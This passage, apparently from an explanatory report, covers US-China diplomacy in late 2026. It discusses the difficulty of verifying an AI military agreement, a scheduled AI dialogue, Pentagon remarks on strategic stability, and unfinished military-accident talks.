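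TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring it would be extremely hard, and knowing where the chips were would not help, because a military could let a machine choose a target and have an officer press a button a second later.

The governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether anyone raised verification there.

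Relations were otherwise improving slowly. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). American and Chinese officers had held two rounds of talks in November on avoiding crises and dangerous encounters. But the two governments still hadn't finished a memorandum on preventing military accidents, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it.
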